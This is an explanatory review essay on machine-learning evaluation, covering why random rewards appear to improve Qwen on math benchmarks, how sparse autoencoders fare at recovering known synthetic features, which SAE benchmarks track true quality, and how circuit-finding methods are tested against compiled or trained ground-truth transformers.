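Training with coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 70.8%. But Wu and colleagues found that, before any such training, the model scored 72.2% without the official chat template and 50.6% with it. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning to handle the template. Measured from 72.2%, even the gain from rewarding correct answers shrinks from 29 points to about 6, although the two teams' settings may not match exactly.

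Other changes to the prompt have similar effects. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding a single worked example to the prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, again without training. It attributes the low default score partly to the model repeating itself at the end of about 20% of its answers, which could prevent it from giving a final result. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the random-reward experiments, describes an irrelevant prompt that added 19.4 points over the default one.

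The template lowers Qwen's score even on problems the model has not memorised, which is evidence against the idea that it works only by interfering with memory. If it did, contamination would still explain the gain. In the results of Wu and colleagues, averaged over sixteen answers per question, Qwen gave 29% fewer correct answers with the template on MATH-500. It gave 22% fewer on MinervaMath and 39% fewer on LiveMathBench, where it could complete almost none of the problems from their first 60%. So contamination probably makes Qwen's MATH-500 scores too high in general, but the model can lose and regain many points without it.

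### Can clipping turn noise into a signal?

Random rewards might strengthen a model's formatting, use of code or recall of memorised answers, but this doesn't explain how random rewards can push the model in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues attributed this to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far a token's probability can move before the model generates new answers.

The algorithm divides the token's new probability by its old one. If the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, a reward that would push it further out has no effect, but one that would push it back still counts. Random rewards therefore cancel out on average while the ratio is inside the range, but only push it back when it is outside.

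Wu and colleagues, who accept this account, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its ratio can never reach 1.2, because the probability would have to exceed 1. Its probability can fall below the lower limit of 0.68, but the remaining pushes then raise it again. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and is pushed back from both. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already very likely to write, which they think includes the memorised answers for MATH-500.

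When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in June 2025, but made clipping their main explanation when they revised the paper in February 2026.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had by then disputed it in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Random rewards often raised the score with clipping turned off, and sometimes lowered it with clipping on. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

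The calculation is less convincing than the runs. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of each update averages out to zero, so a much smaller push could still dominate over hundreds of updates if it always went in the same direction. The runs vary a lot from seed to seed in both studies, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. In a group of *G* answers, of which *n* are correct, they define the damage as the credit that the correct answers should have received but did not. On average it is

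*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*.

With sixteen answers, the damage is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. The smaller damage may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve. The damage, *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, equals the total credit that an accurate reward would give the correct answers, so random rewards remove all of that credit on average, however strong the model is. Shao and colleagues had similarly pointed out that if most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones.

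### Gains outside Qwen, and on new problems

Chen and colleagues also found gains in a version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training collapsed at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. They took this as evidence against contamination as the cause of the gains, but both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have been contaminated, gained less. So contamination is probably not sufficient for a large gain, but we cannot tell from these results whether it is necessary.

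*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. Llama almost never wrote code on these puzzles, before or after training, so Qwen's tendency to write Python cannot explain every gain from spurious rewards.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of the model's internals, supports the memorisation explanation. It traces the effect to particular layers, which it describes as switching the model from reasoning to recall. But for these tests, the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. A model that had only learned to format its answers would show the same pattern, so this criterion partly assumes that the model had memorised the answers.

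Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against contamination as the full explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used synthetic arithmetic problems to test versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Some versions improved a great deal under random rewards, even though the problems were newly generated.

One experiment compared a version of the model from the end of pretraining with one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, sixteen times each. When the answers came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The two versions gained different amounts from identical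 data, so the quality of the answers cannot be the whole explanation.

Mao and colleagues emphasise the best runs, which can mislead. In one run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0% on the earlier version's answers. That run accounts for nearly all of the average gain of 4.5 points, and the other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses information about correctness that the random rewards did not contain.

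Mao and colleagues also replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and write the answer in a set form, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. Since the training contained no real questions, the model could not have been practising the recall of particular answers. It may have learned to follow the requested format or, as the researchers think more likely, begun to use skills it already had.

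The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing a new training method on several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as controls. Researchers should also test the model with several prompts before training and record its best score. If the method raises scores no more than random rewards or a different prompt template does, the gain is not evidence that the method works.

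### Controlling what the model learned before RL

With Qwen, researchers have to infer what the model already knew. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training their small model from scratch on generated arithmetic stories. Each story is based on a graph of quantities, with an arrow for each arithmetic operation. They took separate portions for pretraining, mid-training and RL from 30 billion tokens of this material, so that no problem would appear in more than one stage.

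Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, and RL used 200,000 samples. RL on problems just beyond the pretraining range raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. Pass@128 did not rise within that range, but it was already close to its maximum there, so it had little room to improve.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears directly on the dispute about Qwen. They pretrained models on problems with two to twenty operations set in one kind of story, added two-operation problems set in a second kind, and varied the second kind's share of the data. They then ran RL on both kinds equally, with problems of every length. When the second kind had made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not teach the models to solve its longer problems. When it had made up 1%, the models learned to solve even those with twenty operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60%.

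If the one per cent is a share of tokens, it still amounts to 100 million. But these models had seen only the simplest problems of the second kind, so they could not have memorised the answers to the long ones. Prior exposure can therefore determine whether RL works even when no answers have leaked. This fits the OLMo results, in which random rewards produced large gains only once the model had entered mid-training, although Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of giving random rewards.

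They also found that mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than RL alone with the same amount of computation. A team that compared two RL methods on models with different mid-training could easily mistake the effect of mid-training for an effect of the RL method.

### Separating reasoning from remembered facts

Few researchers can pretrain a large model from scratch just to control which facts it learns. SynthWorlds pairs real names with invented ones, so researchers can study existing models by changing the documents instead of the training. In some of its tasks, the model must combine several facts to answer a question, and in others it must get from one page to another by following links.

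A model that relied only on the documents should do about equally well in the real and invented worlds, but the models did better with real names. Letting them look up the documents narrowed the gap without closing it.

The same comparison could help explain a gain from RL. Suppose training raises a model's score from 50% to 60% with real names, but only from 30% to 31% with invented ones. Most of the gain would then depend on what the model remembers about the real world. If both scores instead rose by ten points, remembered facts would be an unlikely cause. The model might have become better at reasoning, or it might only have learned the answer format, which is the same in both worlds. To tell these apart, the team would need to test other prompts and do a training run with random rewards.

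## Do sparse autoencoders find features that are known to exist?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are supposed to break the activity inside a language model into meaningful parts, but nobody has a list of the true parts to compare with the results. When a model trained with RLVR solves a mathematics problem, researchers can at least check its answer against an answer key.

### Features and superposition

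For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called its activations. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, the list has 2,304 numbers, so we can picture the list as an arrow in a 2,304-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the arrow is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. This assumption is called the *linear representation hypothesis*.

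Such a space has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on more synthetic features than the networks had dimensions. The networks could store the extra features in overlapping directions, an arrangement known as *superposition*. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that superposition is worthwhile when features are rarely active together, because the network gains capacity with only occasional interference.

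Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "contract law" have a similarity of 0.15. If "dog" is active with a strength of 5, then measuring the activations along the "contract law" direction gives 0.75, even though the text has nothing to do with contracts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

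An SAE tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a list *f* of values called latents, most of them zero, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

*f* = σ(W_enc(*a* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc)

*â* = W_dec *f* + *b*_dec

The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction that belongs to one latent, so the second line adds up the directions of the active latents. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets *b* to minimise

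L = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λS + αL_aux.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using too many latents. In the standard version, S is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions add the last term to revive latents that never become active.

Other types of SAE limit the number of active latents differently. TopK keeps only the *k* largest for each activation, BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to rebuild the activation from its first few latents alone, which encourages those latents to represent general concepts.

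The loss has no term for the true features, since nobody knows them. Researchers hope that the best way to reconstruct activations from a few latents is to use the model's own features.

An SAE may score badly on a language model because it missed the features or because the metric is a poor measure of what the SAE found. The linear representation hypothesis may also be wrong for some features, which could lie along curved surfaces and have no single direction for the SAE to find.

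### SynthSAEBench

To remove the last of these explanations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Their program makes each activation as follows:

1. It draws a random number for every feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together. The thresholds give the most common feature a 40% chance of being on and the rarest a 0.05% chance.
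2. It applies a hierarchy. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which "golden retriever" might sit under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature can stay on only if its parent is on, and only one child of the same parent can be on at a time.
3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5, and scales it by the strength of the parent.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds the results together and adds a fixed offset.

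About 34 features are on at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by finding each direction's largest overlap with any other direction and averaging these values, which gives about 0.15.

They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data, and score them in two ways. The matching score pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. For L latents with directions *w* and N features with directions *d*, it is

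MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) · Σ |*w*ⱼ · *d*ᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. With 4,096 latents, an SAE can get a perfect score by recovering a quarter of the features.

F1 measures whether each latent is active at the right times. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that occur when its best-matching feature is on. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. Then

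F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a feature appears 160 times and its latent is active 100 times, 80 of them when the feature is present. The latent's precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting came close to an F1 of 1. Supervised probes, which are linear classifiers each trained on labelled examples of one feature, averaged 0.974. This positive control shows that the activations contain information about the features and that a linear classifier can extract it.

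The comparison slightly favors the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested them on the 4,096 most common features and used labels to tune each probe's threshold, but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero. Part of the gap may therefore come from latents having badly placed thresholds rather than wrong directions.

### When better reconstruction means worse features

Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time. At each step, they take the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the activation, then subtract its contribution. They reconstructed the activations better than any other type of SAE, but had poor matching and F1 scores.

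To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed, so the features overlapped more when there were fewer dimensions. More overlap worsened reconstruction for the other SAEs but improved it for Matching Pursuit, even though Matching Pursuit's matching score and F1 fell. They concluded that Matching Pursuit was using accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the activations without learning the features. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction and might have mistaken it for progress.

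The benchmark also reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern.
- Supervised probes beat SAEs at detecting concepts.
- The number of active latents trades precision against recall.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

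Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that results on the benchmark transfer to language models. The evidence is encouraging, but they knew the patterns in advance, and the same pattern can have different causes in the two settings. The main ranking held when they changed the correlations, firing rates and depth of the hierarchy. But when they made the features' strengths vary much more, the standard SAE had the best matching score. They acknowledge that they don't know how to set many of the benchmark's parameters to match a language model.

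### Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built a toy with far more overlap and got much worse results. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of twenty active at once and no correlations or hierarchy. Unlike the SynthSAEBench SAEs, theirs had as many latents as true features, and they set the target number of active latents to the true average.

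They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

In the first version of the toy domain, all 3,200 features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three). TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

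In the second version, some features were much more common than others. Explained variance was about 71% for all four types of autoencoder, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The rarest appeared about once in 300,000 samples, so the autoencoders may have missed some features because they saw too few examples of them.

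In both versions, the SAEs that recovered almost none of the known features still had an explained variance between 0.67 and 0.73. A researcher who saw only that number could easily think the SAEs had worked. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

### Random baselines in real models

Korznikov and colleagues then looked for the same problem in language models, where the true features are unknown. They trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random values, or allowed to move only slightly from them. If these SAEs did as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests, good scores on those tests would be weak evidence that an SAE had learned real features.

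The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single latent detects a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
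| Decoder kept close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe what activated each latent and another use that description to predict when the latent would be active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on this interpretability test, and the SAE whose decoder was kept close to its random initial values scored 0.88.

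No single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The fixed decoder came closest on probing, and the constrained decoder came closest on causal editing. In 30 comparisons per test, covering two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing.

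The constrained decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that starting point. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder could learn a great deal. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the causal-editing score fell from 0.73 to a still surprisingly high 0.68.

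The baselines therefore show that these tests separate learned features from largely random ones much less clearly than researchers had assumed, but not that trained SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They did not test transcoders, which are related tools that imitate what a layer computes but may compute it differently.

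### Why do the two toys disagree?

In SynthSAEBench, the best SAE does fairly well. In the other toy, most SAEs find almost nothing. The toys differ in several ways.

| | SynthSAEBench | *Sanity Checks* toy |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Features active at once | 34 | 20 |
| Typical largest overlap | 0.15 | about 0.4 |
| Latents in the SAE | 4,096 | 3,200 |
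| Correlation and hierarchy | yes | no |
| Recovery score averages over | latents | true features |

Overlap is the most obvious explanation. For N random directions in D dimensions, the typical largest overlap is roughly

√(2 ln(2N) / D).

This gives 0.42 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. For SynthSAEBench it gives 0.16, close to the reported 0.15. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also offer a simpler formula, √(ln N / D), but it gives 0.11 and so understates their own figure.)

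The total interference differs too. When an SAE measures the activations along one feature's direction, the result also includes a small contribution from every other active feature. With *k* random directions active at similar strengths, these contributions add up to about √(*k*/D) of a feature's usual strength. This fraction is 0.21 in SynthSAEBench and 0.45 in the other toy.

But overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly every feature in the toy that had more overlap. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond SAEs*. They kept 768 dimensions and an average of sixty active features, made all features equally common, and increased the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288. By the formula above, the typical largest overlap rose only from 0.15 to 0.16, and the interference stayed at about 0.28. Yet the average similarity between TopK's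 directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 to 0.18, barely better than random directions. The standard SAE's average similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.37.

As the number of features quadrupled, each one also became a quarter as common. In a million samples, a feature appeared about 19,500 times in the smallest toy and 4,900 times in the largest. The SAEs may have needed more examples or longer training, although another method that Choi and colleagues tried could recover nearly all the features from the same data.

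The scores also measure different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over latents, so the 12,288 features that their SAE has no room for don't lower its score. Korznikov and colleagues measure the share of all true features that the SAE recovers. By that measure, even a perfect SAE in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's setup could score only 25%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that compares such results, likewise cautions that the percentages come from different generators, SAE types and matching rules, and do not estimate a common recovery rate.

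Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench. With twenty active latents, TopK had an average similarity of 0.64 with the true features and Matryoshka had 0.31, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of the five types they tested, which did not include TopK. Korznikov and colleagues don't say how many latents their SAEs had. With a hundred active latents, TopK reached an average of 0.83, which an SAE with 4,096 latents could hardly achieve over 16,384 features. So they probably used more latents, or averaged over latents instead of features. Either way, the ranking of SAE types on this dataset seems to depend on the training settings as well as the data.

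### Is the autoencoder at fault?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEs fall short on SynthSAEBench even though its features are exactly linear. They conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. They are replying to defenders of SAEs, who often suggest that SAEs do badly on language models because the features there are not exactly linear.

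The first part of this argument is sound. SAEs can fail even when all features are linear, so their poor results on a language model are not evidence of nonlinearity. But a language model could also have nonlinear features, and we cannot measure how much those would harm SAEs by using a toy domain that has none.

The argument also holds only if the toy is easier than a language model in every respect that matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose an overlap of 0.15 because they estimate that a billion features would overlap by about that much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They also calculate that even ten trillion features would have a typical largest overlap below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions. The toy may therefore be harder than a large language model in this respect.

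Another possible cause is the width of the SAEs. With 4,096 latents, an SAE cannot give each of 16,384 features its own direction. It can often reduce its reconstruction error by blending several features into one latent, especially if they tend to occur together, so even perfect optimisation might produce mixtures instead of true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the true dictionary, so researchers need methods that recover some features cleanly even when there is no room for all of them. That is a reasonable goal for a benchmark, although "always" is an assumption, since the number of features in a language model is unknown. Their reply doesn't establish how much of the shortfall comes from the width. To find out, researchers could train the same types of SAE with 16,384 latents on the same data and compare how well they recover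 the 4,096 most common features.

The other toys show that SAEs can fail even when they are wide enough. The SAEs in *Sanity Checks* had the right width, but three of the four types failed. The fourth, TopK, succeeded on the same data, so the features could be found.

Choi and colleagues found even stronger evidence against the usual SAE design. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents in one quick pass. Choi and colleagues instead solved a small optimisation problem for each activation *x*, choosing the non-negative coefficients *a* that minimise

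½‖*x* − W*a* − *b*‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁.

Here W is the dictionary of directions learned so far, *b* is an offset and the last term penalises the sum of the coefficients. They then re-estimated the nonzero coefficients without the penalty, updated the dictionary and repeated these steps. They also discouraged directions that were active together from becoming too similar. This method recovered nearly all the features in all sixteen versions of their toy, including those where SAEs failed. Since the data were the same, the failures must have come from the SAEs or their training.

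The quick encoder seems to be only part of the problem. Choi and colleagues took dictionaries learned by ordinary SAEs and recalculated the coefficients by optimisation. For the standard SAE in the smallest toy, the correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.83 to 0.98. In the largest, where the dictionary was already poor, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. A better encoder can't make up for a dictionary of wrong directions, so it has to be used while the SAE is learning the dictionary.

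Choi and colleagues recovered the features better by using a more powerful encoder. This seems to conflict with the Matching Pursuit result, which led Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to suggest that more powerful encoders easily overfit. But Choi and colleagues' method optimises all the latents together, whereas Matching Pursuit selects them one at a time. Their toy setup also had independent features and enough latents for all of them. Running their method on SynthSAEBench, at both widths, would help show which of these differences matters.

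Some failures would occur with any SAE. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites theoretical work arguing that sparse coding can in principle recover features in superposition. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. SynthSAEBench mostly avoids this problem, because a parent feature can be on without any of its children.

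The way researchers prepare the activations can also make a sound SAE look bad. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated why SAEs with the same settings had almost no dead latents (latents that never become active) on GPT-2 but over 70% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They generated activations with a constant offset of known size and found that a larger offset produced more dead latents. The same relationship appeared across 454 combinations of model and layer. Subtracting the average activation cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. The problem matters less for language models, since they could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. But the study is a good example of using a toy to isolate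 one fault and then confirming the explanation by removing that fault in a real model.

### Which benchmarks track true quality?

Known features can also be used to test the metrics. SAEBench is a widely used collection of tests for SAEs on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of three of its tests:

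- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that this does little harm to the recognition of others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies partly on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession. It then removes the latents linked to the cue and checks whether the classifier stops relying on it.

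If a test works, SAEs that score better on it should also recover the true features better. Chanin measured this with the rank correlation between test score and feature recovery, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are reversed. The results below are for features common enough that he expected the SAEs to learn them.

| Test | Correlation with matching score | Correlation with F1 |
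|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing of single features, 4 latents | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing of single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing of feature combinations, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks the matching score reasonably well, but F1 less consistently. It also passed a negative control for single features. When Chanin used rare features that the SAEs were not expected to learn, sparse probing's correlation with the matching score was between 0.01 and 0.23. The test can identify a bad SAE, but it can't reliably rank good ones. With sixteen latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

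TPP did badly at its usual setting of ten latents. Removing more latents improved its correlation with the matching score, but that correlation was even higher for features the SAEs were not expected to learn.

SCR misranks some SAEs at its usual setting, also ten latents, although its overall results look acceptable. It scored a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In other versions of the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, where there are no true features to compare with, TPP and SCR scores both fell as training progressed when 500 latents were removed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

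He found that the most reliable test overall was sae-probes, a variant of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% when he repeated the test on the same SAE. It was also the best of the quality tests at telling very different SAEs apart, though it was less able to separate four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Low noise and sensitivity to differences don't by themselves show that sae-probes measures the right thing.

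Chanin could not check the interpretability and causal-editing tests against the synthetic features, because the first needs real text and the second needs a working language model. Instead, he tested them on a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B after shuffling its decoder, so that each latent had the wrong direction. The causal-editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The sparse-probing score stayed at about 0.86 and the interpretability score at 0.79, because neither test uses the decoder.

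This changes how we should read some of the random baselines in *Sanity Checks*. The SAEs with a fixed random decoder still had a fully trained encoder, so their good probing scores show that probing cannot detect a bad decoder, not that random features score well. When Chanin randomised the whole SAE and matched only the number of active latents, sparse probing fell from 0.86 to 0.74 and interpretability from 0.79 to 0.69. Both tests therefore distinguished the random SAE from the trained one, but without a random SAE for comparison, a researcher could mistake 0.74 for the probing score of a weak SAE that had learned something.

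## Do circuit-finding methods recover a known algorithm?

Researchers look for circuits to learn how a model uses its features, which even a complete list of those features would not explain. A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. A connection, or *edge*, carries one component's output to another.

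The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. In a simplified version of their circuit, one attention head detects that "John" occurs twice, a second passes the name on, and a third raises the score of every name except that one.

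### How the methods choose components

Most methods test a component by changing its activity and observing the output, which is called *activation patching*. For the IOI sentence, a researcher might also run the model on a version that ends "Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher then reruns the original sentence, but gives one component the activity it had on the altered sentence. Let *m* be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If *m* falls sharply, the component matters for this task.

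ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) applies this test to edges. It starts at the output, works back towards the input, and removes every edge whose effect is below a chosen threshold. The remaining edges are the circuit. Testing each edge separately takes many runs of the model, which is slow when the model is large.

Attribution patching saves time by estimating all the effects at once. If a component's activity is *a* on the original input and *a*′ on the altered one, then

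effect ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*.

The last factor is the gradient, or how fast *m* changes as the activity changes. The estimate can be badly wrong when *m* doesn't change at a steady rate. Suppose *m* equals *a* until *a* reaches 1 and then stays at 1, and the swap lowers *a* from 3 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A variant that uses *integrated gradients* averages the gradient over several points between the two activities. With five points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6, much closer to the true effect.

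Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask that switches components or edges off, with a penalty for leaving too many on.

### Human-found circuits are a poor answer key

When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023, they tested it mostly against circuits that people had found by hand. But people find circuits with much the same patching experiments, so ACDC's circuit can match theirs because both missed the same component. If ACDC finds a component that people overlooked, the test counts it as a mistake.

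Gupta and colleagues checked the IOI circuit that had served as the answer key for ACDC. They swapped the activity of one component of GPT-2 Small at a time and counted how often the output changed. It changed 2.8% of the time on average for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. They left the first layer's MLP block, which isn't in the circuit, out of these averages because the original study had not examined it. Swapping that block's activity changed the output 99.9% of the time.

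The human account may still be right, because an important component can have a small effect if other components do the same job when it fails. The first MLP block may also process every word in a way that all tasks depend on, in which case disrupting it would break the IOI circuit even though the block isn't specific to that circuit. But a method's score against the human account doesn't show whether a disagreement is the method's mistake or the annotators'.

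### Compiling a program into a transformer

One way to know which algorithm a circuit-finding method should recover is to write the network's weights directly. Tracr, a tool from Lindner and colleagues, compiles a program into transformer weights, so the resulting network runs that program by construction. The programs are written in RASP, a small language designed around the operations a transformer can perform.

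A Tracr network has mostly zero weights and no superposition. It contains almost nothing besides the circuit, so it could be too easy a test of circuit-finding methods. On one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of a Tracr network's weights with that of an ordinary trained network, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for a network trained by their own method.

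### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Gupta and colleagues used this method to train the 86 small transformers in InterpBench. The chosen algorithms come from 85 RASP programs and a simplified IOI circuit. One program, for example, computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". Suppose it first marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and then averages the marks. The training works as follows:

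1. Assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the new network. In the example, an MLP block might do the marking and an attention head the averaging. Leave some heads without a step.
2. Draw two inputs, a base such as "a x a b" and a source such as "x x a b".
3. Pick one step, such as the marking. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the marks from the source. The marks are now 1, 1, 0, 0 instead of 0, 1, 0, 0, so the final answer is 0.5 instead of 0.25.
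4. Run the network on the base, but give the assigned component its activity from the source. Penalise the network if its answer differs from the algorithm's 0.5, and update the weights.
5. Pick a component with no assigned step and swap its activity in the same way. Penalise the network if it no longer gives the correct answer for the base, 0.25, and update the weights again.
6. Run the network on the base without any swap, penalise errors, and update the weights a third time.
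7. Repeat with new inputs until the network passes both kinds of swap test on all the validation data.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, lacked step 5, so a network could pass the other tests while unassigned components took part in the computation. Suppose the algorithm is 3*x* + 2 and the assigned component computes it correctly, but one unassigned component adds *x* and another subtracts it. The two cancel out, so the error shows up only when one of them is swapped. Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned components often affected the output in networks trained with the earlier method. With step 5 included, swapping an unassigned component hardly ever changed the answer in nearly all the networks, and changed it in at most 9% of cases in the rest.

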